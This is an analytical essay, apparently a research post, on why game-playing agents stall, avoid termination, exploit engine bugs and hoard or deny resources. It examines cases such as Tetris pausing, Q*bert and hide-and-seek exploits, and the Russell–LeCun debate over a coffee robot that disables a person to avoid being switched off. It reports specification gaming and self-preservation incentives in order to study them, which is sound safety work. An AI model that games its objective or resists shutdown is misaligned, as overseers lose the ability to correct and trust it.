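This could also explain the Tetris pause, since the measures of progress the program found for Tetris appear to include frame counters. When the program compared openings, it added up only the futures in which its measures rose. If defeat made them fall, a future ending in defeat would have contributed nothing, while a paused future with one rising counter would have contributed a little. The program would then have paused even though its objective did not penalize losing. Someone could check this by removing from the objective every byte that rises during a pause and rerunning the program from the same position.

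The long pause in Bubble Bobble also gave the program time to search. In 1,000 frames it ran about 100 rounds of search. With Murphy's settings, each round added five new random futures and seven altered copies of the best one, so the pause allowed it to try roughly 500 new futures and 700 variations. But the program scored each opening by what happened in memory afterwards, and that score did not include the benefit of further search. The extra search time was only a lucky side effect of the pause, though an observer could easily have concluded that the program was playing for time.

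Murphy's program used the same settings for every game, and in several of them it threw away lives. In Super Mario Bros., Mario finished a difficult level and then jumped straight into the first small pit of the next one. Murphy believes this was the best available future by the program's measure. Dying set Mario back only one screen, the objective did not include the number of lives, and the other futures probably made little progress. In Bubble Bobble, Bub wasted his early lives, apparently because dying quickly returned him to the corner where he started. In Pac-Man, Pac-Man ran into the ghosts when 13 dots were left and none of the futures reached any of them.

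This mixture makes more sense if the program avoided death only when death lowered the values it was tracking, or when it could find a better action. A general tendency to avoid losing would not produce it.

### Hiding in StarCraft II

In 2017, before AlphaStar, researchers at DeepMind and Blizzard reported a clearer case of hiding. They trained agents from scratch to play StarCraft II against the easiest built-in opponent, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. A game with no winner after 30 minutes was a tie. They tried three network designs, with 100 training runs for each, and no agent learned to win even one game. The most successful agent avoided constant losses by lifting its buildings off the ground, which the Terran race can do, and moving them out of attack range. The weak opponent had trouble destroying them all before time ran out.

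This agent was not rewarded for keeping its buildings, so it learned this protective habit from outcomes alone. The stalling rule described earlier also predicts this behavior for an agent with no chance of winning. Hiding was the best response only for an agent that had failed to learn the rest of the game, since a competent player would almost always beat this opponent and earn 1 instead of 0.

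This was the best agent from many runs, and the researchers do not report how many others found the same trick. Repeating the training with a tie worth −1 would be useful. Hiding would then earn the same as losing, so without discounting, the reward would give the agent no incentive to hide rather than lose.

The researchers also trained agents on the game's built-in score instead of its result. Most of these agents left their starting workers mining and built nothing. They were just as passive, but their passivity suited the score, since almost anything else they tried would have interrupted the mining.

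### Tennis agents that would not finish a point

In Atari Tennis, a match is a single set, and the final score is the number of points the agent won minus the number it lost, from −24 to 24. Harb and Precup (2017), in *Investigating Recurrence and Eligibility Traces in Deep Q-Networks*, trained a standard deep Q-network, the type of agent used in Gathering. Its scores ranged from −24 to 0. They watched its games and found that it ended up exchanging the ball with its opponent until the timer ran out. Its score depended on how many points it had lost before the exchange began.

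Agents could do better than stall under this reward, because other agents learned to win under the same rules. Harb and Precup also trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one frame to the next. Some of these used eligibility traces, which spread the credit for a reward over many earlier steps in a single update, in this case up to 21. With the standard settings, the recurrent network without traces reached a score of 20 after 45 rounds of training, and the one with traces took 62. So the agents did not need eligibility traces to escape the stalling policy.

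The traces seemed to make winning more robust. At a higher learning rate, the network with traces reached 20 points in 27 rounds, while the network without them never got above zero. With a different method of updating the weights, both networks learned faster, but the one without traces twice went back to stalling after it had learned to beat its opponent. The standard deep Q-network never learned to win with either method.

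Harb and Precup suspect that the delayed reward causes the problem. An agent that hits a winning shot earns nothing until the ball has passed the opponent, and an agent early in training rarely wins a point, so it is hard to learn which shots win points. Returning the ball safely is easier to learn, and it stops the agent from losing points.

The agent probably stalled to avoid losing points rather than to avoid the end of the match. Its reward came from points, and a long rally prevents scoring. An agent that could not win points would have the same reason to keep the ball in play even if the match never ended.

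The tennis simulation described earlier had a similar problem, though the reward seems more to blame for it. In early versions, Mohan's agents often reached the 750-step limit in what the paper calls "endless defensive loops". Agents trained with an early reward that deducted 5 for each lost point used the safest kind of return 87 per cent of the time. The simulator's basic probabilities for rally shots help explain why caution was advantageous.

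| Shot | Wins the point | Loses the point | Rally continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 16% | 15% | 69% |
| Neutral | 9% | 7% | 84% |
| Defensive lob | 6% | 5% | 89% |

If a won point is worth 1 and a lost point −5, an aggressive shot has an expected reward of −0.59, a neutral shot −0.26 and a lob −0.19. If the match will run to the step limit anyway, the agent loses least by playing the shot least likely to end the point.

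Mohan later reduced the penalty for a lost point to 1 and added a bonus of 0.05 for each shot that kept a rally going, so that agents would receive feedback more often. Without the bonus, the expected reward per point is about 0.13 for an agent that plays only neutral shots, 0.09 for one that only lobs and 0.03 for one that only attacks. With the bonus, it is 0.39 for the neutral player, 0.50 for the lobber and 0.14 for the attacker, which makes the lob, the most defensive shot, the best of the three. These figures leave out fatigue, the opponent's skill and the simulator's other bonuses, so they are only a rough guide to what the agents faced.

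To end the loops, Mohan penalised unfinished matches, increased the penalty for each step, rewarded attacking play and changed the chances of a rally continuing. The simulator also began to award any match that reached the limit to the player who was ahead. The final agent still lobbed heavily, but its matches against an equally skilled opponent lasted about 550 steps on average, well short of the limit. Because several changes were made at once, it is hard to say which stopped the stalling.

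### Pommerman agents that never place a bomb

Agents that learn to play Pommerman, a research version of the console game Bomberman, commonly learn not to place bombs, even though bombs are the only way to clear a path or attack an opponent. *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019) attributes this finding to *Pommerman* (2018), which introduced the game. Four agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board, separated by walls, some of them wooden. An agent can move, stand still or place a bomb, which explodes ten steps later and destroys any wood or agents within reach. The last agent or team standing wins, and the game stops after 800 steps.

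An untrained agent's bombs are mostly a danger to itself. In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated how often an agent moving at random would be killed by its own bomb. After placing the bomb, the agent can take any of five actions on each of nine steps, which gives about 1.95 million possible paths. On a typical starting board, roughly 40 per cent of these paths kill it. In the worst case they considered, a long corridor with a powerful bomb, only one path is safe.

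If the chance of dying from each bomb is x, the chance of dying by the time an agent has placed k bombs is

1 − (1 − x)ᵏ

Gao and colleagues say that an agent might easily need eight bombs to reach its opponents. The table shows how the risk grows. The 16 per cent is their figure for an empty board, the safest possible layout. The last two rows show how the risk changes as an agent gets better at escaping.

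| Risk per bomb | After 1 bomb | After 4 bombs | After 8 bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 87% | 98% |
| 16% | 16% | 50% | 75% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 34% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 8% |

An agent that moves at random therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of surviving long enough to attack anyone, and it receives no reward for getting that far. The formula simplifies by assuming that every bomb is equally dangerous. It also describes only the start of training, since an agent that has learned to step out of the way faces much less risk. But an agent needs to place bombs to learn this, and it learns from most of its early experience that bombs are followed by death.

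Whether avoiding bombs is also a sensible response to the reward depends partly on the score for a draw, which varies between studies. Gao and colleagues gave 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so under the stalling rule a weak agent would do better to sit still. *Backplay* (2018) uses 1 for a win and −1 for anything else, and Kartal and colleagues also scored a draw as −1. A draw is then as bad as a loss, so hiding until time runs out appears to gain nothing.

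Discounting changes this. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper on the same game, used a discount factor of 0.999. At the start of the game, a death on step 10 is then worth −0.99, while a tie on step 800 is worth −0.45. An agent that blows itself up can therefore more than halve its expected loss by no longer placing bombs, even though a death and a tie give the same reward before discounting.

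Gao and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, which makes a win 100 steps away worth about 0.00003, too little to affect an agent's behaviour. They therefore added shaped rewards, including 0.5 for killing an opponent, 0.01 for each piece of wood destroyed, and 0.001 for moving to a square the agent had not visited recently, which was meant to discourage camping. But the penalty for dying was still 1, so a bomb that destroys just one piece of wood is worth placing only if the chance of dying from it is below 1 per cent. For a beginner, that chance is about 40 per cent.

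Even so, the evidence suggests that the main obstacle was learning to survive. Gao and colleagues trained one agent against opponents that never moved, and it won none of about 400,000 games. They then added a module that removed any move certain to kill the agent, without changing the reward. The new agent learned to win, and later won about 42 per cent of its games against three copies of a standard hand-written opponent, where an equally strong player would win about 25 per cent. In *Backplay*, agents started training from positions near the end of a recorded game, then from earlier and earlier ones. They learned to play well with a draw worth −1 and no shaped reward, while ordinary training achieved little.

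An agent can also be rewarded for hiding if its opponents destroy themselves. Kartal and colleagues call such rewards deceptive because the agent did nothing to bring about the win, which makes win rates hard to interpret. They report that an agent with standard training averaged a reward of −0.27 against a rule-based opponent on a smaller, two-player board, which corresponds to winning about 36 per cent of its games. Without a count of the bombs the agent placed, readers cannot tell how many of those wins came from attacking. *Skynet* (2019) describes a similar problem in the team version, where an agent that "just camps" receives the full reward when its partner eliminates both opponents.

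*Automated Gaming Pommerman* (Singh, Dhull and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that appears to have learned this kind of hiding. It looked for a corner between two walls and waited there for the others to eliminate themselves. The paper reports only five games, and the agent scored −1 in all of them, so the strategy was not working well.

### Agents that die on purpose

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player collects points while running from a coyote. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) report in *Trial without Error* that an agent learned to die at a precise moment in the first level. Dying sent it back to replay part of that level, which earned it more points than going on to the second level. They describe this as a local optimum, meaning small changes to the policy would make it worse, but a very different policy would do better.

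Giving up a life in Road Runner is not as opposed to termination avoidance as it looks, because the episode continues while the agent has lives left. The agent gave up a life to spend more time where it knew how to score, much as Bub died to get back to his corner. Play continued after the deaths in both games, so neither case shows whether the agent would have avoided a final game over.

Saunders and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the penalty for dying on the first level was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. At unpredictable times, agents still became stuck with policies that got them killed quickly. A temporary failure in training is a more likely explanation than the pursuit of points, and such a failure could also explain odd behaviour that looks protective.

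### Three different causes

A stalling agent has failed to learn something if another policy would have earned more under the same reward. Otherwise, stalling is a correct response to the reward. Sometimes that objective measures the wrong thing, such as a music counter, and the stalling is an artefact of it.

| Case | Was there a better policy? | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing in Tetris and Bubble Bobble | None that the search had found | Artefact of the objective |
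| Mario jumping into a pit | Perhaps, with a longer search | Artefact of the objective, which left out lives |
| Lifting buildings in StarCraft II | Yes, winning | Failure to learn, then a correct response to a tie worth 0 |
| Rallying in Atari Tennis | Yes, recurrent networks won | Failure to learn |
| Endless loops in Mohan's simulator | Probably not, under the early rewards | Correct response to the reward |
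| Avoiding bombs in Pommerman | Yes, once an agent could survive them | Failure to learn, made worse by discounting |
| Dying in Road Runner | Yes, though hard to reach | Failure to learn, helped by a loophole in the scoring |

Some of these classifications are uncertain. No one trained a different kind of learner on the early reward given to Mohan's agents, so the evidence that they responded correctly to it is the simulator's probabilities and the fact that the loops stopped after the rules changed. The classification of Murphy's program is based on a suggestion about one game that seems to fit another.

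Only some of these cases would count as specification gaming, which in AI safety usually means behaviour that satisfies the stated objective but defeats the designer's purpose. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced a widely used list of such cases, limits the term to clear hacks, "not just suboptimal solutions". That excludes rallying for a score of 0 when 20 is within reach. DeepMind (2020) reported that the list had grown to around 60 examples. Such lists are good evidence that a behaviour can occur but little evidence of how often it does, because people don't submit ordinary failures, such as an agent that played badly and lost on time.

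The cause of stalling also affects what to expect from more capable agents. Stalling that comes from a failure to learn should become rarer as training improves, as it did in Atari Tennis when recurrent networks replaced the simpler network. If the reward favours stalling, however, more capable agents should stall more reliably, because they are more likely to find that strategy. For example, if a tie is worth more than a loss, even an excellent StarCraft II player should hide its buildings when it meets an opponent it can't beat. Of the trained cases, the lifted buildings and the endless loops are therefore the most relevant to worries about stronger systems, even though those agents were weak.

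None of these researchers compared how the same trained agent behaved when ahead and when behind, which would be the most direct test of whether it stalls to avoid losing. The standard Atari Tennis agent never finished ahead, and the StarCraft II agent never won a game. The recurrent tennis network that twice went back to stalling would be a good subject because it had previously learned to win. Researchers could save a copy after it had gone back to stalling and start it from various winning and losing scores. If it rallied endlessly at every score, it had probably just lost the ability to attack, whereas attacking when ahead and rallying only when behind would be much better evidence that it had learned to stall to avoid losing.

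## How can exploiting a bug be told apart from strategic acquisition?

The simplest way to tell whether an agent is exploiting a bug or acquiring something useful is to fix the bug and see what the agent does next. Some of OpenAI's hiders got rid of a ramp by pushing it through the arena wall, which the physics engine should not have allowed. Others locked the ramp or pulled it indoors, so keeping it from the seekers was useful with or without the flaw. In other cases, the agent has no reason to repeat the behaviour once the bug is fixed.

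Lists of surprising behaviour tend to mix bug exploits with strategic acquisition. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories about evolved programs, has separate sections on badly specified goals, software flaws, and valid solutions that nobody expected. In this kind of evolution, a computer makes many altered copies of a program, scores them, and builds the next generation from the best. One of the valid solutions is a form of opponent denial. Small robots searched for food and could signal with a blue light. In experiments that favoured competition, some still lit up when they found food, but then drove behind the food source, which hid the light from their rivals.

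### Four tests

- The patch test: does the gain vanish when someone fixes the flaw?
- The engine test: would the behaviour survive in different software with the same rules?
- The resource test: does the resource do any work in reaching the rewarded outcome?
- The human test: would a skilled human player call the move legal?

There are two ways to run the patch test. Running the finished policy in the patched game shows whether its gain depended on the flaw, while training a new agent there shows whether agents would reach the same end by other means. In NERO, a video game in which robots evolve while people play, robots learned a wiggle that exploited a bug in the game engine and let them walk up walls. Lehman and colleagues report that once the developers had fixed the bug, the robots walked round the walls instead. Getting past walls was useful even without the bug, which had only made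 it easier.

Retraining can also reveal a second flaw. Physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it returned a solution with every atom at the same point. After they patched their model, the next solution broke a different physical law.

The engine test can catch flaws that nobody has identified, because two teams of programmers are unlikely to make the same obscure mistake. But some solutions that involve no mistake also fail it. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved electronic circuit that could distinguish two frequencies, but only at the temperature of the laboratory and on the chip used to evolve it, even though nothing was wrong with the chip. Failing the engine test therefore shows that a behaviour depends on specific conditions, which may or may not include a bug.

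Adding small random disturbances is an easier check. The standard Atari emulator gives identical results for identical button presses, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) therefore had the emulator repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. According to earlier work they cite, this badly hurts agents that exploit the emulator's predictability but does little harm to more robust ones. However, legal strategies can also be fragile. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved a Breakout agent that opened a hole in the brick wall and sent the ball through it, a strategy other agents had also learned, but the same network quickly lost when the starting conditions were different.

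The resource test is the same as capping red's logs in the river game. The human test is the least reliable because players disagree about what is fair, but it can catch wins that seem wrong even though all the software works.

### Endless lives in Q\*bert

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops a character around a pyramid of cubes, chased by a snake called Coily, and earns 25 points for each cube changed to the right colour. The manual by Parker Brothers (1983) gives only one way to get rid of Coily: luring it off the pyramid by hopping onto a flying disc. This earns 500 points, as much as changing 20 cubes. A player who hops off the edge without a disc loses one of four lives.

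Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained networks to play by making 798 altered copies in each round and combining the 50 with the highest scores. One agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until Coily was beside it and jumped off the edge. Coily followed, and the agent received the points for killing it, then repeated the cycle.

Researchers have given two conflicting explanations of why the agent did not run out of lives. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the agent lost a life with each jump but earned enough points to gain another. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, wrote that the game fails to count the jump as a lost life, and that this was a known bug. The agent was exploiting a flaw if the game didn't count the deaths, but if it earned the lives back with points, it had found a worthwhile exchange within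 the rules.

The game's manual suggests a bug. In this version, Parker Brothers awarded one extra life after the first five rounds and another after every four rounds from then on, with none for points, so an agent that never finishes a round should never gain a life. According to Parker Brothers' manual for another home version, players of that version did earn lives for points, the first at 6,000 and another every 12,000 after that. Under those rules, an agent would have to kill Coily 12 times for the first extra life and 24 times for each later one. Since the game shows the remaining lives at the top of the screen, anyone with a recording of the agent could check whether the number falls when the agent jumps.

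Assuming this is a bug, the agent would lose a life with each jump in a patched game. With four lives, it could then score at most 2,000 points this way, compared with a previous record of around 24,000 for AI agents. The agent also never built up a stock of anything, and lives mattered only because they let it keep scoring, so this is a poor example of resource hoarding even though "endless lives" sounds like one.

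A second agent completed the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random, while the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. In BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, doubted that the arcade version would behave the same way, so this trick would probably fail the engine test. The fault could lie in either the Atari cartridge or the emulator. In the hobbyist thread *AI beats Qbert in all new way* (LS650, 2018), one user suspected the emulator, while another recalled seeing the same thing once on a real console. A third suggested that Coily's position was overwriting the timer that ends the level, but had not tested the idea.

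### The move that crashed other programs

In 1997, students in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Lehman and colleagues recount that one student evolved a neural network that could place moves on squares extremely far away. It won many games by opening with such a move. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

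A grid with a million squares on each side has a trillion cells. At one byte each, it needs a terabyte of memory, far more than a student's computer had in 1997. A program that stored only a list of occupied squares would have needed one more entry, so the distant move would have wasted a turn against it.

Replacing the tournament software would not have changed anything, because the flaw was in the opponents. The result of the human test is also mixed. The move is legal on an infinite board, and the tournament's rules counted a crash as a loss, but a human player would see no reason for the move to win.

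The move fits the definition of opponent denial if memory counts as a resource. It used up memory that the rival needed and the winner could not use, and evolution favoured it only because of its effect on rivals. However, the network's only input was the board position, which contained no information about any player's memory, so the move is no evidence that the network represented memory as something to take away.

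### The same bonus until time runs out

Toromanoff and colleagues trained agents on 61 Atari games. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappeared whenever the agent changed level, and the agent repeatedly collected the same bonus until time ran out, ending with a poor score. Agents found very similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The researchers ended any game in which five minutes passed without reward, but a loop that keeps producing rewards never triggers that limit.

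This loop passes the patch and engine tests. As far as anyone has reported, the bonuses reappear by design, so there is nothing to patch, and the loop would work in any faithful copy of the game. A skilled human would call it legal but bad play. Although it looks like greed, it fails the resource test, because the bonus is the reward itself, like an apple in Gathering, and does not help the agent get anything else.

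Toromanoff and colleagues describe the Bank Heist loop as suboptimal, which makes it a failure to learn, whereas the CoastRunners boat scored more by circling than it would have by finishing the race. But the Bank Heist agent was trained on a modified version of the game's score. Every reward was clipped to the range from −1 to 1, so a large reward counted for no more than a small one. In Bowling, this taught the agent to avoid strikes and knock down pins one by one. If clipping also made the Bank Heist loop more attractive, the agent may have been closer to the best policy for its own reward than its score suggests. Training another agent on unclipped rewards would help to settle this.

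### Hiders that left the arena

The hiders that ran out of the arena behind boxes combined a sound tactic with a gap in the rules. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* lists this escape among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment. The designers set a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. Staying hidden is worth 2 points a step, so if the penalty applies on every step outside, leaving can never increase a hider's total reward.

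When the designers removed the walls and had one hider play one seeker with that penalty in place, some hiders still carried boxes as moving shields. The retrained agents kept the part of the behaviour that did not depend on the missing boundary. Carrying a box helped hide the agent, as an opaque box would block a seeker's view in almost any engine. Running away forever worked only because nobody had set a boundary for the play area, and most people who play hide-and-seek would call it cheating.

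### Classifying the better-known cases

Many of the better-known cases involve no bug. In the table, an engine exploit depends on a flaw in the game's software or physics. A scoring loophole uses rules that work properly, but earns reward without achieving what the designers wanted. Behaviour is strategic if it uses working rules to gain or withhold something that affects the rewarded outcome.

| Case | Classification | Reason |
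|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar's extra workers | Strategic, or a harmless habit | Mining worked as designed, but nobody has tested whether the workers helped it win |
| AlphaStar's raids on workers | Strategic denial | An ordinary human tactic that hurts the opponent's economy |
| OpenAI Five's denies | Denial with its own reward | A legal move that the designers paid for directly |
| Tagging rivals in Gathering | Strategic, when apples are scarce | The beam worked as designed and left more apples for the shooter |
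| Locking ramps | Strategic denial | Hiders used an intended action, and found another method where ramps had no lock |
| Pushing ramps through walls | Denial by engine exploit | The purpose survives a patch, but the method does not |
| Box surfing | Strategic tool use by engine exploit | The box gets seekers into the shelter, but only through a quirk of movement |
| Locking unused boxes | Strategic denial | A legal action that pays only because seekers can surf |
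| Circling in CoastRunners | Scoring loophole | The targets paid points as designed |
| Lifting buildings in StarCraft II | Legal termination avoidance | The game allows it, and a tie paid more than a loss |
| Pausing Tetris | Scoring loophole | The button worked, but the scoring program probably counted time passing as progress |

Box surfing is hard to classify because the answer depends on what counts as a rule. Seekers can surf because agents in the simulation can push themselves along in mid-air, which a person standing on a crate can't do.

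Whether surfing passes the engine test depends on how the movement rule is stated. The simulation lets agents push themselves at any time, and surfing would still work in any engine that followed that rule. It would fail the test if the rule were that agents walk. Human players might disagree about surfing in the same way, depending on whether they saw the game as a video game with its own physics or as an imitation of real hide-and-seek.

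The patch test is more useful here. Suppose the designers allowed agents to push themselves only while standing on the floor or a ramp. Seekers could still climb ramps, so hiders would still have a reason to lock them. But surfing would stop, so hiders would no longer have a reason to lock every spare box. Locking ramps and locking spare boxes look alike on screen, but only the locking of spare boxes depends on the quirk, so retrained hiders should keep locking ramps and stop locking boxes they don't need.

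A similar ambiguity arises in the variant where hiders protected food by pushing the seekers into a corner. The designers had stopped the seekers from moving themselves, but had not fixed them to the floor. *Emergent Tool Use* describes the hiders' strategy as completely surprising. Fixing the seekers in place would prevent the pushing, though hiders might then learn to build walls around them.

The Tetris pause raises a different problem, because every player is allowed to pause. The flaw is in the scoring, which apparently rewarded counters that kept rising during the pause. In another version of Tetris with identical rules, those counters might stop, and the program would then probably gain nothing by pausing. A program penalised for losing would benefit from pausing in both versions. An observer therefore can't tell from the screen whether the behaviour depends on how one cartridge uses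 its memory or would carry over to any game with a pause button. The human test is more decisive, since few players would accept a permanently paused game as a way of not losing.

### Does it matter what the designer intended?

One objection is that "intended" describes the designer, not the agent. Training changes a policy according to the rewards it receives, and nothing in the reward identifies whether it came from a rule or a flaw. The method that produced the Q\*bert agents used only the game scores. For the agent, a software fault is part of the environment. In the Atari game Asterix, Toromanoff and colleagues found that the emulator gives a reward of −1 million when the score reaches 1 million. An agent trained on raw scores would be right to stop short of 1 million, even though nobody intended the penalty.

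Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, accept much of this. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from a robot arm that flipped a block over instead of stacking it on another, as its designers wanted, to Move 37, a surprising move by the program AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They say there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds. They also argue that loopholes don't matter when researchers use Atari games to test learning algorithms, because the aim is to see whether an algorithm can find high-scoring policies, and both Q\*bert agents did well by that standard.

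Designers can make their intentions less vague by writing them down in advance. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small test worlds a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaved as the designers wanted. A high reward with low performance then shows a mismatch that does not depend on anyone's later opinion. Intentions are harder to write down for a large game. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* notes that it is hard to specify precisely which behaviours are desirable. Designers also cannot list a behaviour such as surfing as forbidden if they have never thought of it.

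The better reply to the objection is that the distinction helps to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. One can draw it without mentioning designers, by asking what feature the gain depends on and how many other environments share it. Opaque objects block sight almost everywhere, but only some games let characters steer in mid-air, and the fault that lets a player survive a fall with Coily may exist in only one version of one game. In a new environment, a trained policy can keep its advantage only if the feature behind it is still present.

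This predicts what will happen to a particular trick, but not whether further training will find a new one. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem with simulator bugs is designers' false assumptions about the world, which can also occur outside simulators. Someone building a traffic management system, for example, might assume that the routing software has no security holes. Krakovna and colleagues also expect better algorithms to find more intricate solutions that weaker ones would miss. Bug exploits are therefore weak evidence that an agent will gather resources in other settings, but much better evidence that training can find whatever behavior is rewarded. Training doesn't find such behavior reliably, though. Of three training runs with the same settings, only one produced the agent that could make the Q\*bert platforms blink, and that agent got a low score in 22 of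 its 30 test games.

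## Do game agents hoard and deny only because the rules reward it?

The rules of a game can fully explain why an agent hoards or denies there, and agents might still do the same under many other rules. One common objection to the game cases overlooks this. It runs as follows:

1. In each case, hoarding or denial raised the agent's return under the rules of its game.
2. If a behaviour raises return under the rules, the rules explain why training produced it.
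3. If the rules explain a behaviour, it is no evidence of a tendency that would appear under other rules.

The conclusion is that the cases show nothing about a wider tendency to acquire resources or block rivals.

The first premise is plausible but mostly untested. For example, nobody has checked whether AlphaStar's extra workers helped it win. The second premise is roughly right if the training method counts as part of the explanation, since agents trained with small batches of data never learned to lock ramps under the same hide-and-seek rules.

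The objection depends mostly on its third premise, which is false as a general claim. Red collects five logs because the wide bridge needs five, which explains its behaviour but also suggests that the same training would produce log-gathering in any game where logs build bridges. How general the tendency is depends on how many games and goals make gathering useful, and the objection leaves that open.

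### An argument about a coffee robot

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make a general version of this objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 opinion piece in Scientific American. They do not discuss game agents. They argue that intelligence supplies the means to a goal, not the goal itself, so it "does not generate the drive for domination". In their view, animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and AI systems never went through natural selection. They also cite female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent but have no clear dominance hierarchies.

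Self-play complicates the comparison with evolution because it is also a selection process. It favours strategies that beat the current opponents rather than those that aid survival, and in hide-and-seek these strategies came to include putting tools out of opponents' reach.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered the article in a Facebook thread, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off before it gets the coffee, but it has a button that disables the person. Russell pointed out that the best policy includes pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

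This is correct if pressing the button has no downside. Let the coffee be worth 1 and let p be the chance that the person switches the robot off. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. But if pressing takes one extra step and the discount factor is 0.99, the robot should press only when p is above 1 per cent. Zador had a larger drawback than delay in mind, that other people might retaliate. If they stop the robot with probability r after it presses, then pressing pays off only when r is smaller than p. "Who says that's an optimal solution?" he asked. Russell replied that it was optimal in the problem as he had defined it.

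Russell had shown that one set of rules rewards disabling a person, but Zador doubted that many realistic ones do. Alex Turner, who led the work on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, later complained in a *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that none of the participants had identified the right question. He thought they should have debated how likely it is, in a fixed environment and given some beliefs about the agent's objective, that seeking power is optimal or that agents learn to do it.

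LeCun accepted that subgoals like the robot's can arise, but he thought designers would add terms to the objective to prevent dangerous ones. He noted that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and argued that "instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". Results from OpenAI Five give this last claim some support, because a smaller agent rewarded only for winning learned much more slowly than one with the full reward. But the hide-and-seek agents learned to control boxes and ramps with no direct reward for either, so a weaker incentive can still be enough to produce this kind of behavior.

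### Three ways the rules might be responsible

The rules might explain acquisition in the sense that designers rewarded it directly. OpenAI Five's reward included terms for last hits and denies, so neither is evidence that agents discover useful means. The same applies to games in which production is the score. In *Factorio Learning Environment*, Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) told language models to build the largest factory they could and scored them on the value of everything they produced. A huge factory in that game would show that a model could follow the instruction. Direct reward doesn't explain ramp-locking or the tagging of rivals in Gathering, because neither earned any reward of its own.

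Another objection is that most of these games are zero-sum, so setting back an opponent is part of winning. Ramp-locking and AlphaStar's raids are therefore weaker evidence of how agents would treat anyone who is not an opponent. Zero-sum rules explain hoarding less well, because extra workers use up minerals that they then have to earn back. Nor do the rules make every act of denial worthwhile. Hide-and-seek was zero-sum from the first game, yet hiders built shelters first and began locking ramps away only after about 85 million games. The harvest games were not zero-sum, and agents there still learned to remove rivals when apples ran short.

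The designers may also have supplied the means of denial. Hiders had a lock that seekers could not undo, and the agents in Gathering had a beam that did nothing except remove rivals. The design of such tools affects how readily agents learn to use them. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports that giving each agent its own lock, instead of a lock shared by the team, could drastically increase the experience needed for training. So ramp-locking is poor evidence about how easily denial would arise in a world without locks.

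However, agents in the same arena found other methods when the rules made one less convenient. Hiders that could not lock a ramp pulled it indoors. In the food-protection game, where hiders trapped the seekers in a corner, the researchers varied a penalty for hiders that went near the walls. The penalty originally applied only after the preparation phase. Without it, the hiders learned to trap the seekers in half the time, and one hider stayed inside the trap. When it applied throughout the game, learning took twice as long, and the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner. The seekers ended up trapped in all three versions. No single agent had to find a substitute, because the researchers trained new agents for each version. The results are therefore evidence about what training finds under different rules.

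At least one of the three complaints applies to each of the best-known cases of denial by trained agents. In the harvest games, agents got no reward for tagging and the game was not zero-sum, but they tagged rivals with a beam made for that purpose. The hiders that improvised were playing a zero-sum game. It would be much stronger evidence if a trained agent improvised a way to shut out a rival without being rewarded for the rival's loss itself.

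### Is dependence on the rules what the thesis predicts?

Instrumental convergence is a claim about which means are useful given an agent's goals and environment, so its defenders can accept that the rules explain each case. On Tarsney's definition, roughly, a means is convergent if an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. This implies that an agent should acquire things only where they help. Agents that fired when apples were scarce but not when they were plentiful behaved as one would expect from the thesis.

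Bostrom claimed both that some things would help agents achieve many goals and that many agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad separates these claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most game agents have nothing comparable to weigh against winning. An agent with a single reward is about the most likely kind to pursue whatever is useful to it, so studying games probably leads us to overestimate how often agents in general do so.

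If we accept this reply, agents that acquire resources support the thesis because acquiring them was useful, and agents that don't acquire them support it because acquiring them was not useful. No result could then count against the thesis, so the cases are not evidence for it.

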